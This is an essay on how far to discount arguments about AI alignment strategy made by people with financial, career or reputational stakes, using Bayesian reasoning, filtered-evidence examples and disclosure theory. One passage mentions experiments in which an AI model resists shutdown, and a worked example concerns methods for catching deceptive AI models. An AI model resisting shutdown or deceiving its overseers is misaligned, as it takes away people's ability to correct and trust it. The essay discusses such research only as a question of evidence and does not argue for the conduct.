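# How much to discount arguments about AI alignment strategy made by people with a stake in the answer

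## What is a stake, and why do most informed voices on AI alignment strategy have one?

Most people who argue in public about how to make artificial intelligence safe stand to gain or lose depending on the answer. Some work for the companies that build AI or own shares in them. Others fund the research or write books opposing AI development. Many are also among those who know the subject best, so listeners have to decide how much less weight an argument deserves because of who makes it. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses, as does medicine with research funded by drug companies.

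There are real arguments for and against the claim that a researcher who cares about safety does most good inside a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes the view of Anthropic's sympathisers that only a company at the frontier can do the research that the strongest systems require, set standards that its rivals feel pressure to match, and raise the alarm when something goes wrong. On the other side, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay for people weighing such jobs, points to important work outside the companies, where government safety institutes and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities. Rogero (2025), in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, goes further, arguing that the companies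 select strongly against any research that does not bring them closer to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Both sides of this dispute have a stake in whether people believe the claim. If people believe it, Anthropic hires scarce talent more easily and looks more responsible, its shareholders benefit, and researchers who already took such a job can feel that they chose well. If people reject it, independent institutes keep staff they would have lost, and Rogero's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, wins support for its position.

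A *strategy claim* is a claim about which alignment research, organisations or policies deserve resources. A *stake* is anything a speaker gains or loses depending on the answer: money, a career, status, friendships or a public commitment. An *interested source* is a speaker with a stake in what the audience concludes.

### What the disputes are about

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Developers train a modern system, a large neural network, on data and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell what aims it has picked up. The Public's Radio reports that many people who want to slow AI development think the methods behind ChatGPT made alignment harder. They fear a system that outsmarts its makers while pursuing something its makers never wanted.

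People who share that fear still disagree about what to do. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. The research they favoured most was interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), testing a model's behaviour from outside, and studying governance. They disagreed not only about research but also about policy and which organisations deserve help. When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, some named its support for the leading companies, and some named its calls for a pause.

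The policy dispute has widened since then. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, see regulation as a danger in itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to slow down only if the whole industry does, and as basing the business on AI that speeds up the building of better AI. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices where many people see two sides. The stakes do not divide neatly into two groups either, which matters for anyone trying to discount these arguments fairly.

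### Who holds which stake

The largest sums belong to company staff. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. Early employees hold far more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of the employees now hold more than $10 million. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Until then, anything that lowers the share price also lowers their wealth.

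*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the company's filing that each of the seven holds about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have promised to give away 80 percent, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. The promise changes their stake more than it removes it, because a founder who has pledged shares to charity still wants them to be worth a lot for the charity's sake. Control is also a stake, and Mowshowitz expects a special class of shares to let the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay.

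Google and Amazon are both investors in Anthropic. In June 2026, when Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion, Fortune (2026) put Google's holding at about 14 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, and estimated that Amazon's was at least as large. Google also trains its own frontier models, so it profits from policies that favour either itself or its rival.

The biggest grantmaker also has a stake, though grantmakers look more detached. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI, by Justen's count. Its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson cited by Pollard said they moved that holding into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance grantmaking sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Even without any shares,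 an organisation that has spent half a billion dollars on a field would find it painful to conclude that the field was a mistake.

Nonprofits depend on these donors and compete with one another for them. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Even charities whose work is unrelated to AI have begun to prepare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to grow quickly, and the head of a group that funds research on wild animals told Pollard he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. An alignment nonprofit has even more reason to consider what such donors would like to hear, and it also has a reason to describe its own research agenda as the neglected one.

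Academics have ties to industry and reasons to resent it. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, and found that 27.65 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than one in three. The philosopher Victor Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, argues that people in his discipline face pressure to be critical of AI. Kumar says that journals more readily publish articles that criticise AI, that grants go to people who can name an ethical problem, and that chatbots have made teaching harder and threaten scholars' standing. He is himself an AI enthusiast and discloses a grant from the Templeton Foundation and a research consortium.

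Critics of the companies usually have less money at stake and more reputation. Nate Soares co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that leaves him little room to change his mind. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, attacks the company and the charitable movement around it in a newsletter funded by subscriptions. Venture investors such as Marc Andreessen, who accuse the large companies of using safety talk to get rules that shut out smaller ones, make their money by backing young companies. Attention is also a reward, and it can come suddenly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that someone who had worked at Anthropic for four months drew 142 million views on X with a warning that AI could end humanity.

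Skills and friendships are harder to measure than shares, but they may matter as much. A researcher who has spent six years on interpretability loses a good deal if it turns out not to help, whoever pays their salary. Someone whose friends all work at Anthropic, or all want to shut it down, risks straining those friendships by disagreeing.

### When a stake is a conflict of interest

A stake becomes a *conflict of interest* when it pulls against a duty to judge or advise impartially. Bosten and Kleinberg, following the ethicists Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, say a person has a conflict when somebody relies on their judgement and they have a special interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. The person can have a conflict without giving in to the interest. A company's lobbyist has a large stake but hardly any conflict, because nobody expects impartial advice from a lobbyist.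 An employee who decides whether a new model is safe enough to release has both a large stake and a conflict.

Holden Karnofsky's case shows that a stake need not depend on money. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When he moved to a think tank in 2024 to work on AI policy, a commenter, Adam Scholl, guessed that he might be among the ten people who would personally lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, replied that his wife's Anthropic shares were hers to dispose of, that they carried voting rights, and that selling them would change little. He said he could not claim impartiality while married to the company's president, "equity or no", and that the conflict was significant and not going away. He joined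 Anthropic in January 2025.

People disagree about what counts as a stake. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) urged philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. The philosopher Patrick Lin signed their letter but warned against asking for too much. He doubted that paid travel to a conference should count, and said the same argument could be made for disclosing religious and political affiliations. O'Connor answered that typical policies do cover travel gifts, and that industry differs from religion and politics because it often enters a field to protect a dangerous product. Lin replied that churches and parties also steer research away from things they would rather not have examined. O'Connor's line is probably better for a journal, which needs a workable disclosure form. Someone weighing claims about alignment strategy doesn't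 need a form, and can count religion, politics and free trips as stakes. But the listener then learns almost nothing from knowing that a speaker has a stake, and has to consider its size and direction.

### Three reasons why a stake and a view go together

Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic argues that safety researchers should join Anthropic. Her view fits her stake, and this could have happened in three quite different ways.

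A person with a stake may engage in *strategic misreporting*, which means saying something she does not believe because it benefits her. Mowshowitz suspects something close to this in Anthropic's prospectus, which in his reading mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" for investors. Shultz saw apocalyptic warnings in the same filing. Both descriptions can be fair, since a sentence that startles an ordinary shareholder may seem weak to someone who has followed the company for years. Other critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger, which would be misreporting in the opposite direction. The way to catch misreporting is to look where the speaker has nothing to gain from it: in internal documents, sworn testimony, what she tells other audiences, and what she does with her own money.

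She may believe it because she wants it to be true. *Motivated reasoning* is sincere reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants, and psychologists have measured it in experiments. If so, she is being honest, so her private emails would match what she says in public, and appeals to her honesty would not help. Kumar writes that an author reasoning this way gives weak objections plenty of room and strong ones a few sentences, and draws a stronger conclusion than a fair-minded author would. It helps to have someone check her reasoning closely, preferably someone with the opposite stake, and to agree in advance on what evidence would count against her.

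Or she may have held the view first and taken the job because of it. This is *selection*: people take positions that fit views they already hold, or employers and funders choose them because of those views. Selection can produce near-unanimity even when everyone is honest and unbiased. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 safety researchers, half believe that work inside the companies does good and half doubt it. If 40 percent of the believers and 2 percent of the doubters take jobs there, the companies employ 200 believers and 10 doubters, so 95 percent of their safety staff endorse working there. Among the 790 researchers outside, only 38 percent do.

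Selection is a reason to ask whose views are missing and not to judge a position by how many researchers hold it, but it is no reason to distrust any one researcher's argument. McLean considered whose views were missing from his own sample. Everyone he interviewed already took the idea of existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

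Funding can bias a field through selection in the same way. O'Connor and Callender describe how an industry can support only the research that suits it, as when a soda company funds studies on the benefits of exercise. The literature as a whole can then mislead even if every study is sound. Kumar accepts that this can happen but doubts that a few funded enthusiasts could tilt a field as hostile to AI as philosophy. Callender replied that tobacco and oil companies did a great deal of damage with a minority of the research. I think the history supports Callender, but it leaves open whether AI companies are doing anything similar. Readers can correct for this kind of selection by finding out which questions nobody funded.

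Dates help distinguish the three. Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI an official focus in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic shares cannot explain why Karnofsky takes those risks seriously. They could still affect what he thinks of Anthropic or of a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible in 1998 and turned against the idea over the following years, despite having publicly committed himself to it. Dates can't settle every case, though. If a researcher thinks better of her employer after a year working there, her salary may have biased her judgement, but she may also have learned something.

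### Why the knowledge and the stakes come together

People usually become informed about AI alignment in ways that also give them a stake in it. Companies keep their strongest AI models internal for months before anyone else can use them, and never release some of them, so the people who have studied these models are mostly employees, who hold shares in the company. Justen reports that 71 percent of new AI PhDs now go into industry and 20 percent into universities, whereas the two figures were roughly equal in 2011. Companies pay more, and only they can afford the computing power. Outside evaluators don't depend on the share price, but those who need a company's cooperation to see an unreleased model have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Long experience also creates a stake, even for people with no ties to a company, because ten years of work on alignment gives someone a reputation,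 a circle of friends and a favorite theory as well as expertise.

A listener who ignored every source with a stake would lose a lot of research. In Bosten and Kleinberg's collection, dropping every paper with a company-affiliated author would remove 16,226 papers, and nine in ten of those also have authors with no company affiliation. Excluding work because it had any outside funder would remove even more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 61 percent of the papers it covered from leading AI conferences had outside funding, most of it from public and nonprofit bodies.

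The refusal would also exclude the wrong people. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests and found that 42 percent had industry ties the authors could have disclosed. A rule against declared stakes would keep those authors but exclude Karnofsky, Kumar and Justen, whose employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, because all three stated their ties openly.

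## If an argument can be checked, does it matter who makes it?

Pointing at someone's salary can look like a cheap way to answer their argument. Philosophers call this an *ad hominem* argument, Latin for "against the person", and logic textbooks have usually treated it as a fallacy. Hitchcock (2006), in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy*, sums up the textbook view: an accusation of self-interest is irrelevant to the merits of a position, so a critic has to show what is wrong with the position itself. The reasoning behind that view runs roughly like this:

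1. How well an argument supports its conclusion depends on whether its premises are true and how strongly they bear on the conclusion.
2. The speaker's stake changes neither of those things.
3. A listener who can check every premise and every step can therefore find out how strong the argument is without knowing who made it.
4. So that listener has no reason to apply a discount.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of an argument that can be judged without considering who made it. If a company publishes a proof that its software cannot leak data, and a proof-checking program accepts it, the company's financial interest is no reason to doubt the proof. A customer might still ask whether the theorem covers the leaks she worries about.

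Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea a form in probability theory. His example in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90 percent of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler *screens off* the night. In the same way, Yudkowsky says, the truth of a claim gives rise to arguments for it, and those arguments convince experts. Anyone who has the arguments in full has little left to learn from the expert's opinion:

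P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

He was writing about expertise, but the same reasoning should apply to a stake. If the listener has the whole argument and can judge it, the speaker's motive is no further evidence about whether the argument is right.

### When pointing at a stake is fair

Few listeners can check an argument themselves, which is why some philosophers defend ad hominem arguments. Hitchcock denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. Bondy (2015) argues in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments* that these arguments are often legitimate on ordinary evidential grounds.

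Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, distinguishes good ad hominem arguments from bad ones by asking whether the original argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes only that the speaker is less credible or that what she says is false. His example is a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child could reasonably doubt that she means what she says, but he would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless, because a photograph of diseased lungs is equally good evidence whoever shows it to him.

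The smoking parent's problem is hypocrisy, which differs from having a stake. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, keep the term "circumstantial" for accusations of inconsistency, although many textbooks also use it for attacks on someone's interests. They call those attacks the "bias type" and note that they make nearly the opposite complaint, that the speaker's views fit her interests too well.

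In their example, Wilma, a director of a coal company, argues that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and Bob points out her directorship. That is fair, especially if she hadn't disclosed it. But if Wilma had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have accused her of helping to cause it. Critics can likewise accuse an AI company employee of protecting her shares if she says AI is safe, or ask why she builds it if she says it is dangerous. A critic who is ready to object either way learns nothing from her answer.

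Krabbe and Walton would let the accusation shift the burden of proof onto the speaker, as long as she has some way to meet it. Wilma, for instance, could cite an investigation by an independent agency. An accusation that no evidence could answer "poisons the well". It ends the discussion, and the accuser loses the chance to find out if the interested source was right.

### What a listener cannot check

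Listeners usually can't check every step of an argument about strategy. The Anthropic researcher who urges others to join her may say that managers delayed a release because of something her team found, but an outsider can't confirm it. She also judges that this influence does more good than her work does harm by helping the company compete, and two honest people with the same facts could weigh those differently. She may never say what alternative she is comparing the job with, such as a post at a government institute or leaving AI altogether.

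Rogero's opposite claim, about the research that the companies reject, is similarly incomplete. To check it, a listener would need to know which projects managers turned down and why.

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can do without authority entirely. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence missing from the argument, and judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay, went further, saying that full technical arguments before an audience able to follow them are rare, and that the arguments people state are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people still defer too much when they can evaluate part of an argument. Many years later another commenter worried that people would rely too much on such partial checks, which can miss a single flaw that ruins the argument,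 and added that popular cranks are good at making audiences feel they have followed everything. Both worries have some truth, but partial checking is useful to a listener who keeps track of which parts she skipped.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone who cannot judge a subject herself can choose between two experts on it. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how others rate them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

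A novice who cannot judge the arguments directly can still watch how the experts respond to each other's points. If one expert answers every point and her opponent never answers hers, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman admits that this evidence is weak, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give the same impression.

Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems to. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong. Suppose a junior researcher agrees with the head of her lab 80 percent of the time, whether he is right or wrong. Her agreement adds nothing, and neither would that of fifty colleagues like her. If she instead does her own experiments, and agrees 80 percent of the time when he is right but only 40 percent when he is wrong, her agreement doubles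 the odds that he is right. This matters for open letters about AI, where it is hard to tell how many of the signatories reached the view independently.

Goldman is more cautious about discounting experts for their interests than people who cite conflicts of interest tend to be. Under his rule, a novice may prefer the unbiased expert if she has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other reason to prefer either. He cites research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. In alignment strategy both experts usually have a stake, so the rule seldom helps a novice choose between them. It also fails if a whole field shares a bias. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its findings to outsiders because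 it needs funding.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because events can let a novice check what only an expert could have known beforehand. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked this way, but claims about which grant or career did the most good mostly can't, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

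### When the speaker chooses the evidence

Even if a speaker's premises are all true and checkable, she can mislead by choosing which ones to present. True evidence chosen by someone who wants a particular conclusion is called *filtered evidence*.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, make a diamond more likely. A clever arguer sells his services to the owner of box B, who outbids the owner of the other box. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. His conclusion is evidence of which owner bid more, not of where the diamond is. A curious inquirer might write the same sentence after listing all the signs for both boxes, but her conclusion would have changed if the signs had been different.

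In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that a listener should consider both the fact a speaker reports and the speaker's reason for reporting it. He uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks door 1 of three and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but her best choice depends on that rule. If the host always opens an unchosen door that he knows to be empty, she should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should stay.

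The effect can be very large. Imagine a researcher promoting a new method for catching deceptive AI models. If the method is as good as she says, it succeeds in 50 percent of tests, and if it is no better than the old one, in 30 percent. She shows five tests, all successes. A listener who began with no preference between the two possibilities needs the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The answer depends on how the researcher came to show those five:

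- She ran five tests and reported them all. The ratio is (0.5 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 13, and the listener's confidence should rise from 50 to 93 percent.
- She ran twenty tests, and would have picked out five successes to show whenever she had at least five. The chance of getting at least five is 99.4 percent if the method is good and 76.2 percent if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.3, and confidence should rise only to 57 percent.
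- She ran twenty tests and showed every success she had. Then the other fifteen failed, the ratio is about 0.08, and confidence should fall to 8 percent.

Every statement she made is true in all three cases. Screening off does not help the listener here, and another of Yudkowsky's examples shows why. Knowing what one die shows does not help you predict another until you learn their total. If the total is seven and the first die shows six, the second must show one. The results an advocate presents are like the total, because they depend both on what all the tests found and on how she chose among them. Learning how she chose therefore changes what those results imply about the tests.

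Filtered evidence is still worth something. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) objects to *The Bottom Line* because a convincing case is usually harder to build for a false claim. For example, if the researcher picks from twenty tests but shows ten successes instead of five, the ratio rises to about 12, because a method that works 30 percent of the time produces ten successes in twenty tests less than 5 percent of the time. A selective speaker can make up for her selectivity by showing more evidence, provided the listener knows roughly how much she had to choose from.

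An opponent can also help, which is why courts rely on two biased lawyers to, together, bring out everything relevant. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when only two answers are possible. But alignment strategy has many possible answers, so a debate between someone who wants researchers to join Anthropic and someone who wants to halt AI development may reveal nothing about options that neither of them favours.

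Yudkowsky also warned against using the idea to dismiss any unwelcome argument. People who have followed a dispute for years already know the best evidence for their own side, so they have to take an opponent's new fact into account rather than assume that unseen evidence would offset it. His warning applies best to public evidence. When a company picks its examples from tests that only its staff have seen, even a well-read critic can reasonably suspect that it left out failures.

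### When silence counts against the speaker

Audiences can also pressure a selective speaker to disclose more by assuming the worst about whatever she leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom modeled a case where this works. A salesman can hide facts about his product but cannot lie about them, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. The salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Grossman made essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

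Suppose AI companies all run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can publish its score or say nothing. If the public assumed that silent companies were average, at 50, every company above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish as well, and so on until only the very worst had any reason to keep quiet.

The result depends on demanding conditions. Publishing has to cost nothing, and the public has to be able to verify what the companies publish. A test score might qualify, but an employee's honest impression that her managers take safety seriously does not, because she cannot prove it. The public also has to know that the evidence exists. Suppose half the companies never ran the test and outsiders can't tell which. A company with a poor score can then hide among those with no score. In equilibrium, the public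 credits silent companies with about 41 points, and every company that scored below 41 does best by not publishing. Requiring companies to announce a test before they run it would prevent this, even if they didn't have to publish the score.

Limited attention also weakens the pressure. Milgrom showed that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman can give her the few most favourable ones. A legislator who has time only for a two-page briefing is in the same position. She can allow for the briefing being selective, but she doesn't see the facts it leaves out.

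Real audiences are not as suspicious as the theory needs them to be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of this game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. People listening to claims about alignment strategy rarely get such feedback. An audience that wants full disclosure probably has to ask for the missing results explicitly, and say that it will draw its own conclusions if they don't appear. (Disclosing a financial interest is a different matter, and doesn't show the audience any of the missing evidence.)

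### Researchers who expect a result

Researchers who expect a result can still test for it fairly, provided that different data would have led them to publish a different conclusion. A doctor in 1950 who suspected that cigarettes caused cancer could still count the deaths correctly. Some critics nonetheless dismiss any research whose conclusion they could have guessed from the researchers' views. When an organisation that fears AI will escape human control publishes an experiment in which a model resists shutdown, they reply that it was bound to find that. But every experiment starts from a hypothesis, and people who care about a danger also have a reason to measure it properly, since a bad study can discredit a true warning.

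A listener can look for signs of this. Researchers who publish experiments that went against them are not reporting only their successes, which brings the earlier example closer to the case with a ratio of 13 than to the one with 1.3. If they release the code and every transcript, others can see how often the dramatic behaviour occurred and how hard the researchers had to push for it. If they publish a plan beforehand, readers know how many tests to expect. It is also a good sign when researchers say which of their predictions failed, or that a worrying result in an artificial setting does not make the model dangerous in ordinary use.

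A group could fake some of these signs by publishing a few failures on questions nobody cares about, so a negative result counts most when it hurts the group's main claim. The same signs apply to a company reporting that its safeguards work and to a nonprofit reporting that they don't. They are also easier to check than the research. Someone who can't follow an interpretability paper can still find out whether its authors have ever published a result they didn't want.

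## How can the size of the discount be calculated?

A listener who cannot check an argument still knows that the speaker endorsed its conclusion. That endorsement is weaker evidence the more likely she was to give it whether or not the conclusion was true.

Take the safety researcher at Anthropic who says that people like her do most good inside a frontier AI company. Suppose there is a probability *b* that she would say this whatever the truth, because of her shares, her friends or her wish to have chosen well. Otherwise she gives her honest impression, which is right 80 percent of the time. If the claim is true, she endorses it with probability b + 0.8(1 − b). If it is false, she endorses it with probability b + 0.2(1 − b). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of her endorsement:

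(0.8 + 0.2b) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8b)

Under Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising beliefs on new evidence, the listener multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. Starting from even odds, the results are:

| b | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the endorsement | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 75% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 70% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 29% |
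| 0.9 | 1.07 | 52% | 5% |

The last column shows the weight of each endorsement as a fraction of the weight of one from an unbiased researcher. This fraction is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of 4. Logarithms are used because the ratios of independent endorsements multiply, so their logarithms add. At b = 0.5, it would take between three and four independent endorsements to equal one from an unbiased researcher.

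Even a small bias makes an endorsement much weaker evidence. If a researcher would endorse a claim one time in five whether or not it is true, her endorsement loses about two fifths of its weight. The bias raises her chance of endorsing a true claim only from 80 to 84 percent, but it raises her chance of endorsing a false one from 20 to 36 percent.

The size of the discount depends on how often someone in the speaker's position would say the same thing if it were false. The calculation is the same whether the speaker is lying or has talked themselves into believing it.

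However large b is, the ratio never falls below 1, because the bias adds the same amount to both probabilities. At worst, then, a lobbyist's praise for a policy is no evidence about whether the policy is good, and a listener who concludes from the praise that the policy must be bad has discounted it too much.

That result assumes that the bias operates equally often whether the claim is true or false, which isn't always so. If a company never issues automatic reassurances about a safe AI model but does so 90 percent of the time about a dangerous one, its reassurance has a ratio of 0.87, and a listener at even odds should become slightly more worried. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the extreme case of a known liar, whose claims are evidence for the opposite. They also discuss faint praise, such as a reference letter that calls a university applicant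 punctual and polite. The letter can hurt him because a referee who knew of anything better would have mentioned it.

### How far expertise makes up for bias

The speakers with the most at stake are often the best informed, but their knowledge offsets less of their bias when b is high. If the Anthropic researcher's honest impression were always right, the ratio would be 1 ÷ b. At b = 0.5 the ratio would be 2, which would raise a listener's confidence from 50 to 67 percent, compared with 60 percent if her impression were right 80 percent of the time. At b = 0.1 the listener would reach 91 percent if she were always right and 75 percent if she were right 80 percent of the time.

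An outsider with no stake and an accuracy of 60 percent provides exactly as much evidence as an insider with an accuracy of 80 percent and b = 0.5. This is a reason to take moderately informed outsiders more seriously than people usually do, if any have no stake.

Hahn and colleagues find the same ceiling with a more general method. They average over the possibilities that the source is reliable and that she isn't, which gives a single likelihood ratio for her report. Increasingly strong evidence pushes belief towards certainty if the source is fully reliable, but if she is only partly reliable, belief levels off however strong the evidence she describes, because she might have described it anyway.

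The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed much of this approach for scientific instruments. Their paper *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* compares several ways of confirming a hypothesis with equipment that may be faulty, such as repeating a measurement, measuring something else that the hypothesis predicts, and calibrating the instrument. It treats a faulty instrument as a randomiser, whose readings are unrelated to the truth. Claveau criticises that assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, and the criticism is fair for people with a stake in the answer. A shareholder usually errs in the direction that suits her, whereas a broken thermometer may err in either direction. The formula with b allows for this by making every biased report an endorsement.

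### Statements against interest

Now suppose the Anthropic researcher says that safety researchers should *not* join the companies. Her bias never leads her to say this, so it must be her honest impression. She says it with probability 0.8(1 − b) if the claim is false and 0.2(1 − b) if it is true. The (1 − b) cancels, leaving a ratio of 4 to 1 against the claim whatever b is. A listener who started at even odds should lower the claim's probability to 20 percent, just as if the researcher had no stake.

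Bias makes statements against a person's own interest rare, but it doesn't make them weaker evidence. At b = 0.9, she would speak against joining only 8 percent of the time, even if joining did no good.

The listener has to identify her interest correctly. She may have a quarrel with her manager, or a book contract that depends on a dramatic break with the company. Suppose that when bias decides what she says, there is a 10 percent chance that it pushes her to criticise the company instead. At b = 0.5 the ratio falls from 4 to 3. At b = 0.9 it falls to about 1.5, because most of her criticism then comes from the hidden motive. A small mistake about motive therefore does most to weaken the statements that look most impressive, which come from people with enormous stakes. Warnings by AI companies about their own products are a hard case because critics dispute whether the warnings harm the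 companies at all.

How the listener came across the critic also matters. Take again the hypothetical field of 1,000 safety researchers, in which the companies hire 40 percent of believers and 2 percent of doubters. Suppose that if the claim were true, 600 researchers would be believers, so the companies would employ 240 believers and 8 doubters. If it were false, 400 would be believers, and the companies would employ 160 believers and 12 doubters. An endorsement by a random employee then has a ratio of only 1.04 in favor of the claim, though nobody is dishonest. Doubt from a random employee has a ratio of about 2.2 against the claim, compared with 1.5 for doubt from a random member of the whole field.

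A journalist looking for an internal critic would find one either way, since there are at least eight. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from hearing only that some employee has doubts, even if she is sincere and risks her job by speaking.

### Subtracting a known bias

Many disputes about strategy depend on quantities, such as how long a safety rule would delay new models or what a research programme would cost. If a listener knows that a speaker overstates such a quantity by a fixed amount, he can subtract that amount and lose no information, just as someone who knows that a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high can still work out his exact weight. This is better than trusting the speaker less.

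Usually he knows the bias only roughly, and that uncertainty adds to the ordinary error in her estimate. Statisticians measure both by their variance, the square of the typical error. If s is the typical size of her honest error and t is the typical size of his error about her bias, her corrected estimate has variance s² + t². He should weight it by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance:

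precision = 1 ÷ (s² + t²)

Suppose an official wants to know how many months a proposed testing law would delay the release of a new AI model. He estimates 4 months, give or take 2. An engineer at an AI company, whose honest error is also about 2 months, estimates 10. The company's past estimates of such delays have run 3 months too high, so he corrects hers to 7.

- If he is sure of the 3 months, his estimate and hers both have a precision of 1 ÷ 4. He weights them equally and arrives at 5.5 months.
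- If the bias could easily be 4 months more or less than that, her estimate has a precision of 1 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.05, against 0.25 for his own. She gets one sixth of the weight, and he arrives at 4.5 months.

He still needs to subtract her bias even if he gives her estimate less weight. If he gave her original figure of 10 months one sixth of the weight, he would arrive at 5 months, and half a month of that would come from her bias.

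Asking her for more estimates doesn't help much either. Averaging many estimates from the same company removes the honest errors, if those are independent, but leaves the doubt about the bias. The average of a hundred estimates would still have a variance of just over 16, compared with 20 for one. The official would do better to find out how far off the company's earlier estimates were, because that reduces t.

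### When the speaker expects the correction

Subtraction works if the engineer would give the same figure whether or not she expected the official to subtract from it. That is plausible if she believes her own estimate. But if she is exaggerating on purpose, she can add 3 more months to make up for the 3 that the official will take off. If he expects that, he will subtract 6, and no exact figure she could give would be believable.

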